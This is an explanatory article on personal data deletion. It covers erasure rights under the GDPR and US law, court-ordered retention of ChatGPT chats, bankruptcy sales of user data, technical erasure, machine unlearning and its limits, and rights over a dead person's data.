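The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's right to erasure after leaving the EU, and around twenty US states give residents some right to deletion. People elsewhere may be able to use the GDPR, because it covers companies established in the EU wherever their customers live. Someone in a country with no privacy law can therefore send an Article 17 request to a company in Berlin.

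Without a legal right to deletion, a person depends on what a company offers. Large companies often give all users the same deletion tools because running one system is simpler. If a company promises deletion in its privacy policy but doesn't delete the data, a consumer protection agency may be able to treat the promise as deceptive. It therefore helps to save a dated copy of the policy before asking the company to delete the data, stop selling them and confirm both in writing. The company can refuse, but asking takes little effort.

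### How a promised deletion fails

A company that agrees to erase your data may still have copies in its backups. Suppose it deletes your messages on 1 March and keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The last backup containing your messages, from 28 February, expires on 29 May. If the company restores that backup after an attack in April, it restores your messages too. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup can be unwise, because a backup must stay intact to be useful, but it expects companies to record erasure requests and apply them again to restored systems. Half of the regulators raised concerns about how controllers deal with backups.

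Data is harder to erase once a broker has sold it. European and Californian law both require companies, within limits, to pass deletion requests on to those who received the data. But an insurer may have bought a profile from a broker years ago and combined it with its own records. DROP sends requests only to registered brokers, so they don't go to an insurer or political campaign that only bought data from one.

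Inferences can also outlast the records behind them. A company may delete someone's purchases but keep an inference that they are probably pregnant, or a score for how easily a discount persuades them. A simulation used for prediction needs little else. JD Supra's *California Finalizes Delete Act Regulations Enabling One-click Data Deletion* notes that data brokers must delete inferred data too, unless an exemption applies. But California's general right to deletion covers only what a business collected from the person, so inferences made by a shop or chatbot company may survive. The GDPR treats inferences about an identifiable person like any other personal data.

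A data broker may delete a profile in August and rebuild it in September, because brokers constantly buy new data. The Delete Act therefore requires brokers to keep a suppression list, so that they recognise people who have asked for deletion and don't rebuild their profiles. The list has to hold a little information about each person, ideally only a hash. Europe has no central list of this kind, so Europeans may have to repeat their requests.

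The law may require a company to keep data that a person wants erased. The DNA testing company 23andMe lets customers delete their accounts, but its privacy policy has long said that it and its laboratory will keep genetic information, date of birth and sex to meet legal obligations. A court can also, without warning, order a company to keep data.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's records to show that it reproduced their work. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, so evidence could be disappearing.

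On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had normally removed a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, but now it had to keep those chats indefinitely, even where a privacy law required deletion. The order covered free and ordinary paid accounts, but not business customers who were on the Enterprise plan or whose contracts meant OpenAI never stored their data.

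OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its promises to users who weren't part of the dispute, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so it doesn't cover an order from a New York court. To keep data that Europeans wanted erased, OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims.

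The two sides then agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved this on 9 October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to save chats that users deleted after 26 September, except those from certain accounts that the news organisations had flagged. But the chats it had already saved stayed in storage for the lawsuit. Someone who deleted a conversation in June 2025 therefore got less protection than someone who deleted one that October.

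The news organisations also won access to a sample of 20 million older conversations, after OpenAI had removed identifying details. The users in that sample had no say, and few could have predicted any of this when they typed their messages. Only chats that OpenAI had already deleted or never stored were safe from the order, which is a good reason to delete sensitive chats early.

### Chats in a bankruptcy sale

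A company's promise about data may also lapse if the company fails. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform along with users' data. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, and some users had talked to the same characters for months.

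Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes the data that California's attorney general said was for sale, which included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. It also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. Each chat was linked to a profile, so a buyer could build simulations of the users without first working out who had written what.

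Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a group of states warned the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia formally objected. They pointed out that the company's privacy policy had told users "we do not sell" personal information. They also had little idea who would get users' chats. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the only bidder the company had disclosed was set up one day before the company picked it. Maryland's attorney general, quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, complained that the sale lacked "meaningful safeguards" and asked the court to change the terms of the sale.

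A US bankruptcy court can approve a sale of personal data that would break the bankrupt company's privacy policy, but it must first appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it and hold a hearing.

In early December, a buyer won the auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and adult users' data will move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of under-18s won't. Even if the entire bid were for the data, it would come to less than $2 per adult US account.

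Leaving minors' data out of the sale answers the states' most serious complaint, but the bankrupt company still has their chats until somebody deletes them. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025, yet a year later it still held data from more than two million of their accounts. Adults who don't want the new owner to have their chats are safer asking for deletion before the sale closes, because afterward they would have to rely on a company they never chose.

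23andMe's bankruptcy in 2025 raised the same problem with genetic data from about 15 million customers. A group of states filed an *Objection to Sale* (2025) in June, and some argued that their genetic privacy laws required each customer's consent. In *23andMe Holding Co., et al* (2025), the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered these laws and the ombudsman's advice on opt-in consent, then approved the sale for $305 million. The buyer, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. By then, about 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion.

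23andMe's customers were in a stronger position because they knew who the buyer was, and because many states have laws specifically about genetic data, whereas few have any about conversations with a chatbot. In both sales, though, the data of adults who did nothing went to the buyer.

### What a technical guarantee could cover

When someone deletes a file, the computer usually removes only the entry that records where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until new data replaces them. Deliberately overwriting them works well on a traditional hard disk, but a solid-state drive spreads new data across its memory cells to even out wear, so an attempt to overwrite a file may write to different cells and leave the original data intact.

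NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, revised in September 2025, describes three levels of erasure. Clearing removes data from the places a user can normally reach, so ordinary recovery software can't retrieve it. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, and sometimes leaves the device usable. Destroying also ruins the device, for example by shredding or melting it. A cloud company can't shred a disk that holds thousands of other customers' files, so it needs another way to erase one person's data.

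The best available method is to encrypt each user's data with a separate key from the start, then destroy that key when the user's data must be erased. Every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including copies in backups that the company couldn't easily edit. This works only if the company destroys every copy of the key. Many systems store the key itself in encrypted form, and anyone who can decrypt that version can recover the data. The method also doesn't affect unencrypted copies in search indexes, error logs or an employee's spreadsheet. Since the encrypted data may remain for decades, the encryption has to remain secure for as long as anyone might want to read the data.

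An auditor can check whether a company has erased the accounts it promised to erase by searching a random sample of them for leftover data. If the company failed to erase 1% of the accounts, the chance of finding no leftover data in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, at least in the systems the auditor searched. California's data brokers will have to undergo audits every three years from 2028, according to *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform Update* (Andrusov, Rosemblat and White, 2026).

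Even a perfect audit can't prove that no other copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining the original can't show whether someone has copied it. In 2010, the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way for a small device to prove that it has erased its memory. The checker sends the device enough random data to fill its memory completely, then has it send the data back. A device that returns everything correctly had no room to keep anything else. But the checker has to know exactly how much memory the device has, and the device mustn't be able to get help from another machine. A company with a data centre meets neither condition, and the proof can't rule out copies made earlier.

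Cryptographers have found a way to prove deletion in some cases using quantum physics. An unknown quantum state can't be copied, so someone who receives a message encrypted in quantum states can prove that they destroyed it. This doesn't help with messages and photos that already exist as ordinary files. For those, a certificate of deletion is a signed promise, useful mainly because the company that issued it can be held responsible if it is false.

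### Making and testing a request

Suppose Ines lives in Portugal. She first turns off data sharing and AI training in any account where they are still on. She then asks for erasure, starting with any company that is bankrupt or about to be sold, followed by the companies that hold her chats and voice recordings, since that data is the most useful for imitating her.

Next she asks each company for access to her data under Article 15 of the GDPR, including where the data came from and who received them. She has to do this before requesting erasure, because afterwards the company may have no data left to disclose. As with any archive she downloads, she deletes the reply once she has noted what kinds of data the company holds. If a sale is only days away, she skips this step and requests erasure immediately.

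Her erasure request can be short:

> Under Article 17 of the GDPR, please erase all personal data you hold about me, including messages, recordings, inferred profiles and records under my old email addresses. I withdraw my consent and object to any processing based on legitimate interests, including direct marketing. Please tell me which recipients you have informed, what you are keeping and why, and when the last backup containing my data will expire.

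She closes each account only after the company has confirmed the erasure, because logging in is the easiest way to prove who she is. Then she writes to the brokers and advertisers that the companies named as recipients of her data. If she lived in California, she would file a DROP request on the first day, because it takes minutes and brokers can have 90 days to act on it.

A person requesting erasure keeps a dated copy of each request, the company's replies, and screenshots of their settings and the privacy policy. Californians should also keep their DROP ID, which lets them check and change their request, and should not share it. These records don't need to include the messages the person wants erased.

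If the company doesn't answer within a month, she sends one reminder and then complains to the Portuguese regulator, attaching the request and proof of receipt. If the company refuses, she checks whether its reason covers all the data or only some, because an exception for invoices doesn't cover voice recordings.

To check the erasure, she tries to log in or reset her password, which should fail. Once the last backup should have expired, she sends a second access request that lists her old email addresses and phone numbers. If it turns up messages that the company said it had erased, she can send both replies to the regulator. She can also use a different email address for every new account. If an advert from another company then arrives at the address she gave only to a shoe shop, she knows the shop passed it on or leaked it.

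## Removing a person's data from a trained AI model

A company can delete every message a person sent it and still run a model trained on them. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly for each piece of text. The finished model runs on those weights without the texts, so deleting the texts doesn't change it.

Nobody can simply subtract the effect of Ines's messages from the model's weights. Each training adjustment starts from the weights produced by earlier ones, so her messages slightly altered every later adjustment. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, write that researchers have no efficient way to measure how much one record changed a large neural network. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

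Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. How much this would help Ines depends on what information about her the model retains.

### What a model keeps of a person

A model can memorise some text word for word. Given the opening of an email, it may continue with the exact phone number that followed in the original. This is most likely if the training set contained many copies of the email.

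Facts about a person are often spread across many documents. Ines's job may appear in her profile, a colleague's post and a conference programme, so deleting one leaves the others. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider it practically impossible to find every private detail in a training set taken from the web.

A model also learns the general skill of imitating people. From millions of conversations, it learns how people tease, apologise and change the subject, and how to continue writing in a style after seeing a few examples. Ines contributed almost nothing to this skill, so removing her data leaves the skill intact. Anyone who later gives the model her messages can still use the model to imitate her.

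### Exact and approximate unlearning

The obvious way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to delete the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Other methods try to get the same result for less money, and researchers judge them by how closely they match the result of retraining.

Bourtoule and colleagues define the strictest standard, now usually called exact unlearning. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact if training with a person's data and then unlearning that data gives every possible model the same probability as training without it from the start. Two models with different weights can both meet this standard, because retraining without the data could have produced either.

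Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which two numbers limit, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every set *S* of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *S*) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Here e is about 2.718. If both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact. Suppose a retrained model would have a 1% chance of completing Ines's phone number correctly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned model's chance is at most about 1.1%.

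Most of what people call unlearning in language models meets neither definition. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that nearly all the methods with mathematical guarantees were developed for simpler models, such as image classifiers. The usual methods for language models make unwanted output less likely but provide no proof of what remains in the weights.

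### What exact unlearning costs

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA training, makes exact unlearning cheaper by limiting how far each record's influence can spread. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training set into separate parts called shards.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard, in isolation, so that no model learns anything from another.
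3. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, all the models answer and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

To unlearn a record, the developer deletes it, restores the model trained on it to the weights saved before training on the slice that contained the record, and retrains that model from there. The other models were not trained on the record, so they can stay as they are.

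Suppose a training set has a million records in 20 shards of 50,000, and each shard has 50 slices. To remove Ines's one record, the developer has to retrain one of the 20 models, which is 5% of the work of starting again. The slices reduce this further because the developer only has to repeat the training from the slice that contains her record onward. On average, this is about two thirds of the shard's training, or 3.4% of the total.

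Now suppose Ines has 10,000 messages, scattered at random. Each shard holds about 500 of them, so the developer has to retrain all 20 models. The slices don't help, because the first slice of every shard almost certainly contains some of her messages. Unlearning her data therefore takes as much computation as training from scratch. Even ten scattered records would affect eight shards on average, and a hundred would usually affect all 20.

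The developer could avoid this by putting everything from Ines's account in one shard, which brings the retraining needed back to 5%. This works for a company that trains on its own users' chats, but much less well for text from the web, where other people's posts and messages also contain information about her.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured savings smaller than 20-fold, partly because they handled several requests at once. With 20 shards and 50 slices, unlearning was 4.63 times faster than retraining for a model of shopping habits and 2.45 times faster for one that reads house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the harder task of recognising a thousand kinds of object, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by over 19 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced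 the accuracy loss to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything from that earlier model.

The guarantee also assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on what the model has revealed. Someone who asks for deletion because a chatbot repeated their address breaks that assumption. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes a way to restore a guarantee by choosing the shards independently of one another.

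A developer has to plan for SISA before training, so it can't help with language models that already exist. Removing the data is more realistic when a company trains its next model. If the company has deleted Ines's data by then and starts from scratch, the new model won't learn from those records. This fails if the company builds the new model from the old one's weights or trains it on the old one's output.

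### Limiting a person's influence in advance

Differential privacy limits each record's effect on a model during training, before anyone asks for deletion. Its definition uses the same inequality as approximate unlearning, but compares a model trained with a record to one trained without it. The developer caps how much each record can change the weights and adds enough random noise to hide that change.

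Differential privacy limits how much each record can influence a model, and a smaller ε sets a tighter limit. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as unlearning, because each record still has a small influence. Setting ε to zero would remove that influence, but it would also stop the model from learning anything. If the limit is tight enough, though, each record has little influence left to remove.

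The crucial choice is whether the limit applies to each record or each person. If it applies to each record and δ is zero, the ε for a person is the ε per record multiplied by the number of records. With an ε of 0.1 per record, the guarantee weakens quickly:

| Records from one person | ε for that person | Most that their data can multiply the probability of any result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
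| 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5 | 148 |
| 100 | 10 | 22,000 |

If Ines has 100 records in the data, a result that had a one in 22,000 chance without them could become almost certain, and the developer would still have kept the promise. This is the worst case the guarantee allows, and the real effect may be much smaller.

Restoring the guarantee takes more noise. Suppose a company publishes how many messages in its archive mention insomnia. If each person can contribute only one message, one person's data can change the count by at most 1. The standard method in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. If a person can contribute 100 messages, the noise has to be 100 times as large. According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), noise grows in the same proportion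 for a wider class of calculations.

Protecting each record separately fails against imitation in particular. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that a model can still memorise details that recur across one user's records, such as a bank account number. A person's favourite phrases, opinions and jokes also recur, and these are the traits an imitator wants. The developer therefore has to cap the combined contribution of all a person's records.

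Limiting each person's influence on a model is difficult with emails and chats. If the developer counts each email as the sender's, the limit doesn't protect the person the email discusses. If a woman's friends all write about her divorce, it could end up in the model even though each friend's influence was small. Researchers are working on guarantees that count a message towards everyone involved. For now, a company that advertises differential privacy should say what unit it protects and what value of ε it uses.

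### Whether unlearned information comes back

Chen and colleagues tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details in the energy company Enron's emails, which a US regulator had made public. They trained a small language model on the emails and some news articles, then used each method to try to make it forget the details. They asked the model direct questions, such as what someone's email address was, then briefly trained it further on 50 examples and asked again. The table shows results for three of the methods when the researchers tried to remove a fifth of the private data.

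| Model | Details revealed by direct questions | Details revealed after brief further training |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, and NPO is a gentler version of it. Both seemed to work almost perfectly until further training brought back most of what the original model could reveal. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the data, came close to the results of real retraining, but it made the model much worse at answering ordinary questions about the news. Another method tried to overwrite the details with random ones, but it backfired, and the model revealed 41% of the original details when asked directly.

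The retrained model still produced 13% of the details after the further training, although it had never learned from the emails. Many company addresses follow a pattern, so it could probably guess some of them. The fair standard for unlearning is therefore what a retrained model can produce, which isn't always zero.

Other studies also show that further training can restore forgotten information. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), information from news articles returned after 75 training steps on a small part of the forgotten text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that such results are consistent across studies. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) cites a study in which even training on unrelated data accidentally restored the forgotten material.

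Compressing a model can undo unlearning too. People often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a cheaper computer. Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports tests in which unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the news articles they were meant to forget, but 54% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

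Newer methods hold up better. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), forgetting mostly survived compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reported mixed results when models treated with its method were compressed to 4 bits. The score for remembered facts rose by about 9 points on news articles and fell by 5 on books. In *TULIP* (2026), rephrased questions sharply weakened NPO and a similar method but not the paper's own method, which also withstood mild compression but weakened at 4 bits.

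*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has the most encouraging result on whether further training brings back removed facts. After its method had removed facts on five topics from a model, researchers retaught the model two of the topics. Even after 1,000 training steps, it correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. This result comes from the method's own developers, who can't test every attack, but it shows that removed facts don't always return.

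A test can make unlearning look better or worse than it is. Some methods damage a model so badly that it can't answer anything, which looks like perfect forgetting. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on general questions had fallen to 26%, about what guessing would give. Further training raised it to 55% and also raised the model's score on the supposedly forgotten subject. A tester who looked only at that subject would have concluded that the knowledge had come back, when the training had partly repaired a broken model. Even so, models treated with the methods that looked best before further training usually regained the most forgotten knowledge after it.

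Another common test uses a model's predictions to infer whether a text was in its training set. Chen and colleagues found that this test did worse than chance on the original model, even though that model had learned from the emails. It also did slightly worse than chance on the unlearned model, but because the test couldn't detect the emails before unlearning, this result is no evidence that they were removed.

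### Removing data and blocking answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different aims: removal, so that certain data no longer influence the weights, and suppression, so that certain content no longer reaches users, whatever the weights contain. Developers can suppress content by training the model to avoid it, or by adding an output filter, a program that checks each answer and blocks some.

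Suppressing a person's information, for example with an output filter, may leave it in the model, where someone could extract it. If Ines objects to a company using her messages without consent, a filter doesn't address her objection.

Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model trained without any unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something very like him, because its training set included people's holiday photos from Disney parks. Similarly, a model that has never learned from a patient's records could infer her illness if a user enters her age, address and a few other facts, because it has learned about similar patients.

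Removal and suppression can conflict. To block Ines's phone number, a filter has to recognise it, so the company may have to keep the number she wanted it to delete. Anyone making a request should therefore say which they want. Someone who objects to the use of their data needs removal, someone whose address appears in a chatbot's answers urgently needs suppression, and many people need both.

### When the law treats a model as personal data

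In Europe, the right to erasure covers personal data, so it matters whether a model contains any. The Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so a model is not always anonymous just because it stores weights instead of readable records.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone getting it by asking the model questions, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They may demand stronger evidence for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use.

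Chen and colleagues' results suggest that many unlearned models would fail if people could download them. Further training on 50 examples costs little money, so a regulator could well consider it a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The same models might pass if users could only ask them questions.

According to the EDPB, some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide data about a particular person. Its example is a model trained on someone's voice recordings to mimic their voice. The same reasoning should cover a model trained on someone's messages to imitate their writing. This gives a person in Europe a strong argument for having such a model erased, unless a relative made it at home for private use.

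The Opinion also considers models that companies trained unlawfully on personal data. If the model still contains the data, the unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful too, and another company that wants to use it should check how the developer got the data. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the unlawful training doesn't affect whether that operation is lawful. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for proof of anonymity, since developers benefit from claiming it.

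The rules are still changing. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided in *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in them but not for one that can't. According to Malta's regulator, the IDPC, the EDPB's new draft guidelines on anonymisation take this ruling into account (*EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, 2026). The guidelines are to replace a 2014 document that Opinion 28/2024 relied on (Ravia and Hammer, *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI*, 2026). The public consultation on the draft ended on 30 October 2026.

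The EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) at the same time. In them, it concedes that once a developer has trained a model, "personal data cannot be easily deleted" from it. In one example, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, can't justify this by its legitimate interests. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's candour but argues that its requirements don't always take these technical limits into account.

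In copyright cases, courts have also disagreed about what a model contains. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model wasn't an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on, because it didn't store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they could reproduce. Neither ruling settles when a person can have their data erased from a model.

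### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can also order a company to delete an entire model, a remedy American lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it in several settlements. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. In 2021, the FTC made it delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete customers' images and the face recognition models derived from them.

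Destroying a model removes everything it learned, including information nobody could locate in its weights. It also takes away what the company gained by breaking the law, which a fine may not do. But an individual can't require the FTC to order it, because the FTC chooses its own cases, and none of these three orders concerned a large general-purpose language model. Bogen and colleagues think that deleting a whole model because one person asked for erasure would go too far, since the model was also trained on thousands of other people's data. The remedy suits a model built mainly from unlawfully collected data, or a model of one person.

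### What providers offer

The large chatbot companies let users keep their chats out of training. Opting out is the most effective measure on offer if the user does it before the company trains on the chats, because the model never learns from them. It normally applies only to later training and leaves existing models unchanged. It also doesn't stop a friend whose account still allows training from pasting Ines's messages into a chatbot.

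Opting out is harder for text that companies collect from the web. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away, but a program can ignore it, and the people who posted on the site don't control the file. The EDPB suggests that developers keep opt-out lists so that people can object before their data is collected. To use one, Ines would have to tell the developer which accounts are hers, including any under a nickname, so she would have to weigh the benefit of opting out against the risk of linking the accounts.

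Meta gave its European users a form to object to AI training on their public posts. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop the training, partly because users could object. But Meta said it might still use information about people who had objected if somebody else had posted it.

Output filters work quickly and need no change to the model, but they are crude. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name, which also affected every other Brian Hood. A filter that matches names may also miss a nickname or a description, and it cannot stop a model from copying someone's style in text that never names them.

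OpenAI also accepts requests to remove personal information from ChatGPT's answers. If the company agrees, it will probably suppress the information, since removing it from the weights would require retraining. A chatbot that can search the web may find the information again, so it also makes sense to ask the website that published it to remove it. The draft guidelines go further for sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation. Under them, developers should delete this data from their training sets when a person makes a plausible request, filter it out of answers, and keep checking what their systems produce.

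The most useful request Ines can make to a chatbot company is to delete her chats from its training data before it trains the next model. She can ask it to confirm this separately from the deletion of her account, and to say whether any existing model was trained on her chats. If a chatbot gives out her address or repeats a false claim about her, she should ask the company to block that output straight away.

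### Copies and prompts that unlearning can't reach

A developer that offers a model for download can't remove data from the copies other people already have. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep it, share it or train it further. An attacker could also compare the two versions' answers to work out what the developer removed. Downloaded models make it easy to test whether removed information can be recovered, because no company can monitor or limit the attempts. Some companies let customers train a model through an online service, and Chen and colleagues warn that attackers could use this to recover private data too.

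A future model could imitate Ines without having trained on her data if somebody put her messages in its prompt. Bogen and colleagues cite researchers who call this "ununlearning", because a model can use information in its prompt as if that information had never been removed. Even exact unlearning gives no protection against this, since a model retrained without her data could use the prompt just as well.

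Wellyanto and colleagues' impersonator worked this way, so removing their lead author's data from the model beforehand would probably have made little difference. Most people have written little that a general-purpose model would have memorised, so keeping their private messages away from an imitator matters more than removing them from a model. Well-known writers have more to gain from unlearning, because a model may be able to imitate them from their names alone. However, anyone who owns their books can still paste a few chapters into a prompt.

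## Controlling personal data after death

People lose the right to have their data erased when they die, but the data remain. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) addresses this mainly in Recital 27, part of its explanatory preamble. The recital excludes the personal data of deceased persons from the regulation and lets member states make their own rules.

Some of a dead person's records stay protected because they also concern someone living. If a man's emails mention his Huntington's disease, which children can inherit, they also reveal something about his daughter's health, so she can use her own data rights. Those rights don't cover his jokes, opinions or voice, which are what someone building an imitation of him would want.

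The French data protection regulator, CNIL, still receives few complaints about content relating to dead people, but it cites a forecast that Facebook will have more accounts of dead users than of living ones by 2070 (CNIL, 2026).

### Who may ask for a dead person's data

| Place | Who may ask | Access | Erasure | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Whoever the person named, otherwise the heirs | As the person directed; otherwise what heirs need to settle the estate, plus family keepsakes | As the person directed; otherwise heirs can close accounts | None |
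| Spain | Relatives, partners, heirs and anyone the person named | Yes, unless the person forbade it | Yes, unless the person forbade it | None |
| Italy | Anyone with an interest of their own, a mandate from the person or good family reasons | Yes, unless the person forbade it | Yes, unless the person forbade it | None |
| Portugal | Whoever the person named, otherwise the heirs | Sensitive or intimate data, images and communications | The same data | None |
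| Denmark | Not specified | GDPR rules continue | GDPR rules continue | 10 years |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, under data protection law | No general right | No general right | – |
| China | Close relatives with a legitimate interest | Yes, unless the person arranged otherwise | Yes, unless the person arranged otherwise | None |
| Most US states | The executor, or whoever the user named in a platform's tool | Message contents only if the user agreed | The executor can ask for an account to be closed | None |

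France has the most detailed rules. Since 2016, people there have been able to write directives about what happens to their data after they die. According to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the bill provided for two kinds. A general directive covers all of a person's data and goes to a third party certified by CNIL, while a specific one goes to the company that holds the data. The person has to agree to a specific directive separately, so accepting the company's terms of service isn't enough.

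Heirs get much less if there are no directives. The original bill would have automatically passed the dead person's data rights to them. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed limiting heirs to the information they need to settle the estate, and the final law is similar. France's default is therefore fairly protective, which is fortunate because hardly anyone writes directives. CNIL (2025) concedes that the right is still little known and raises questions in practice. Years after the law passed, the government had not issued the decree needed to set up a central register of general directives.

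Spain, Italy, Portugal and China let people block relatives in advance from accessing their data after death. In Italy, a person can do this by writing to an online service, although the ban can't stop relatives from using data they need to claim an inheritance or defend themselves in court. These bans don't mention simulation, but they are the closest data protection law comes to letting a person refuse to be simulated, because they can keep messages away from the people most likely to make a deadbot.

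Denmark protects personal data for ten years after death. Estonia does so for ten years for adults and twenty for minors, according to the University of Tartu. A fixed period is easy to apply and suits historians, who know when they can open a file, but it suits people worried about simulation much less well. If a Dane dies in 2026, the protection ends in 2036, when anyone who has kept their messages may have far better tools for using them.

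UK data protection rules cover only living people, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 158 UK GDPR* shows, though executors can see health records under a separate law. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 took effect on 2 December 2025, according to The Sovereign Group's *UK Brings The Property (Digital Assets Etc) Act 2025 Into Force* (2026). The Act confirms that things like crypto tokens can be property, so heirs can inherit them, but it gives nobody control over a dead person's messages.

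There is a legal precedent for protecting dead people's belongings better than their remains. *From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dublin professor who advised medical students on robbing graves. Taking a corpse broke no law, but taking a stocking with it could get them hanged. Parliament reformed the supply of bodies to anatomists in 1832.

### The American order of priority

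In the United States, much of the law grew out of disputes over email. When the Marine Justin Ellsworth died in Iraq, Yahoo refused to give his family access to his account. As Castex, Harbinja and Rossi (2017) explain, the company cited its terms of service and a federal law that it said barred disclosure without a judge's order. The family replied that they were his heirs and that the account might contain his last words. In 2005, a Michigan court ordered Yahoo to hand over the emails.

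Almost every state has since adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, or RUFADAA, a model law from 2015. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs, such as an executor. The Act settles whose instructions a company has to follow, in this order:

1. The user's choice in the company's own online tool, if the user could change it at any time.
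2. The user's will, trust, power of attorney or similar document.
3. The company's terms of service.

Because the tool outranks the will, an outdated choice can override a person's later wishes. Suppose a woman used a tool in 2019 to leave her emails to her husband, then divorced him and wrote a will in 2026 forbidding anyone to read them. If she forgot to update her choice in the tool, he can still get the emails.

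RUFADAA also treats the contents of messages differently from the record of who sent them, to whom and when. An executor can get the contents only if the user agreed, but can usually get the record unless the user prohibited it. The company may give full access, limited access or a copy, and may charge a reasonable fee.

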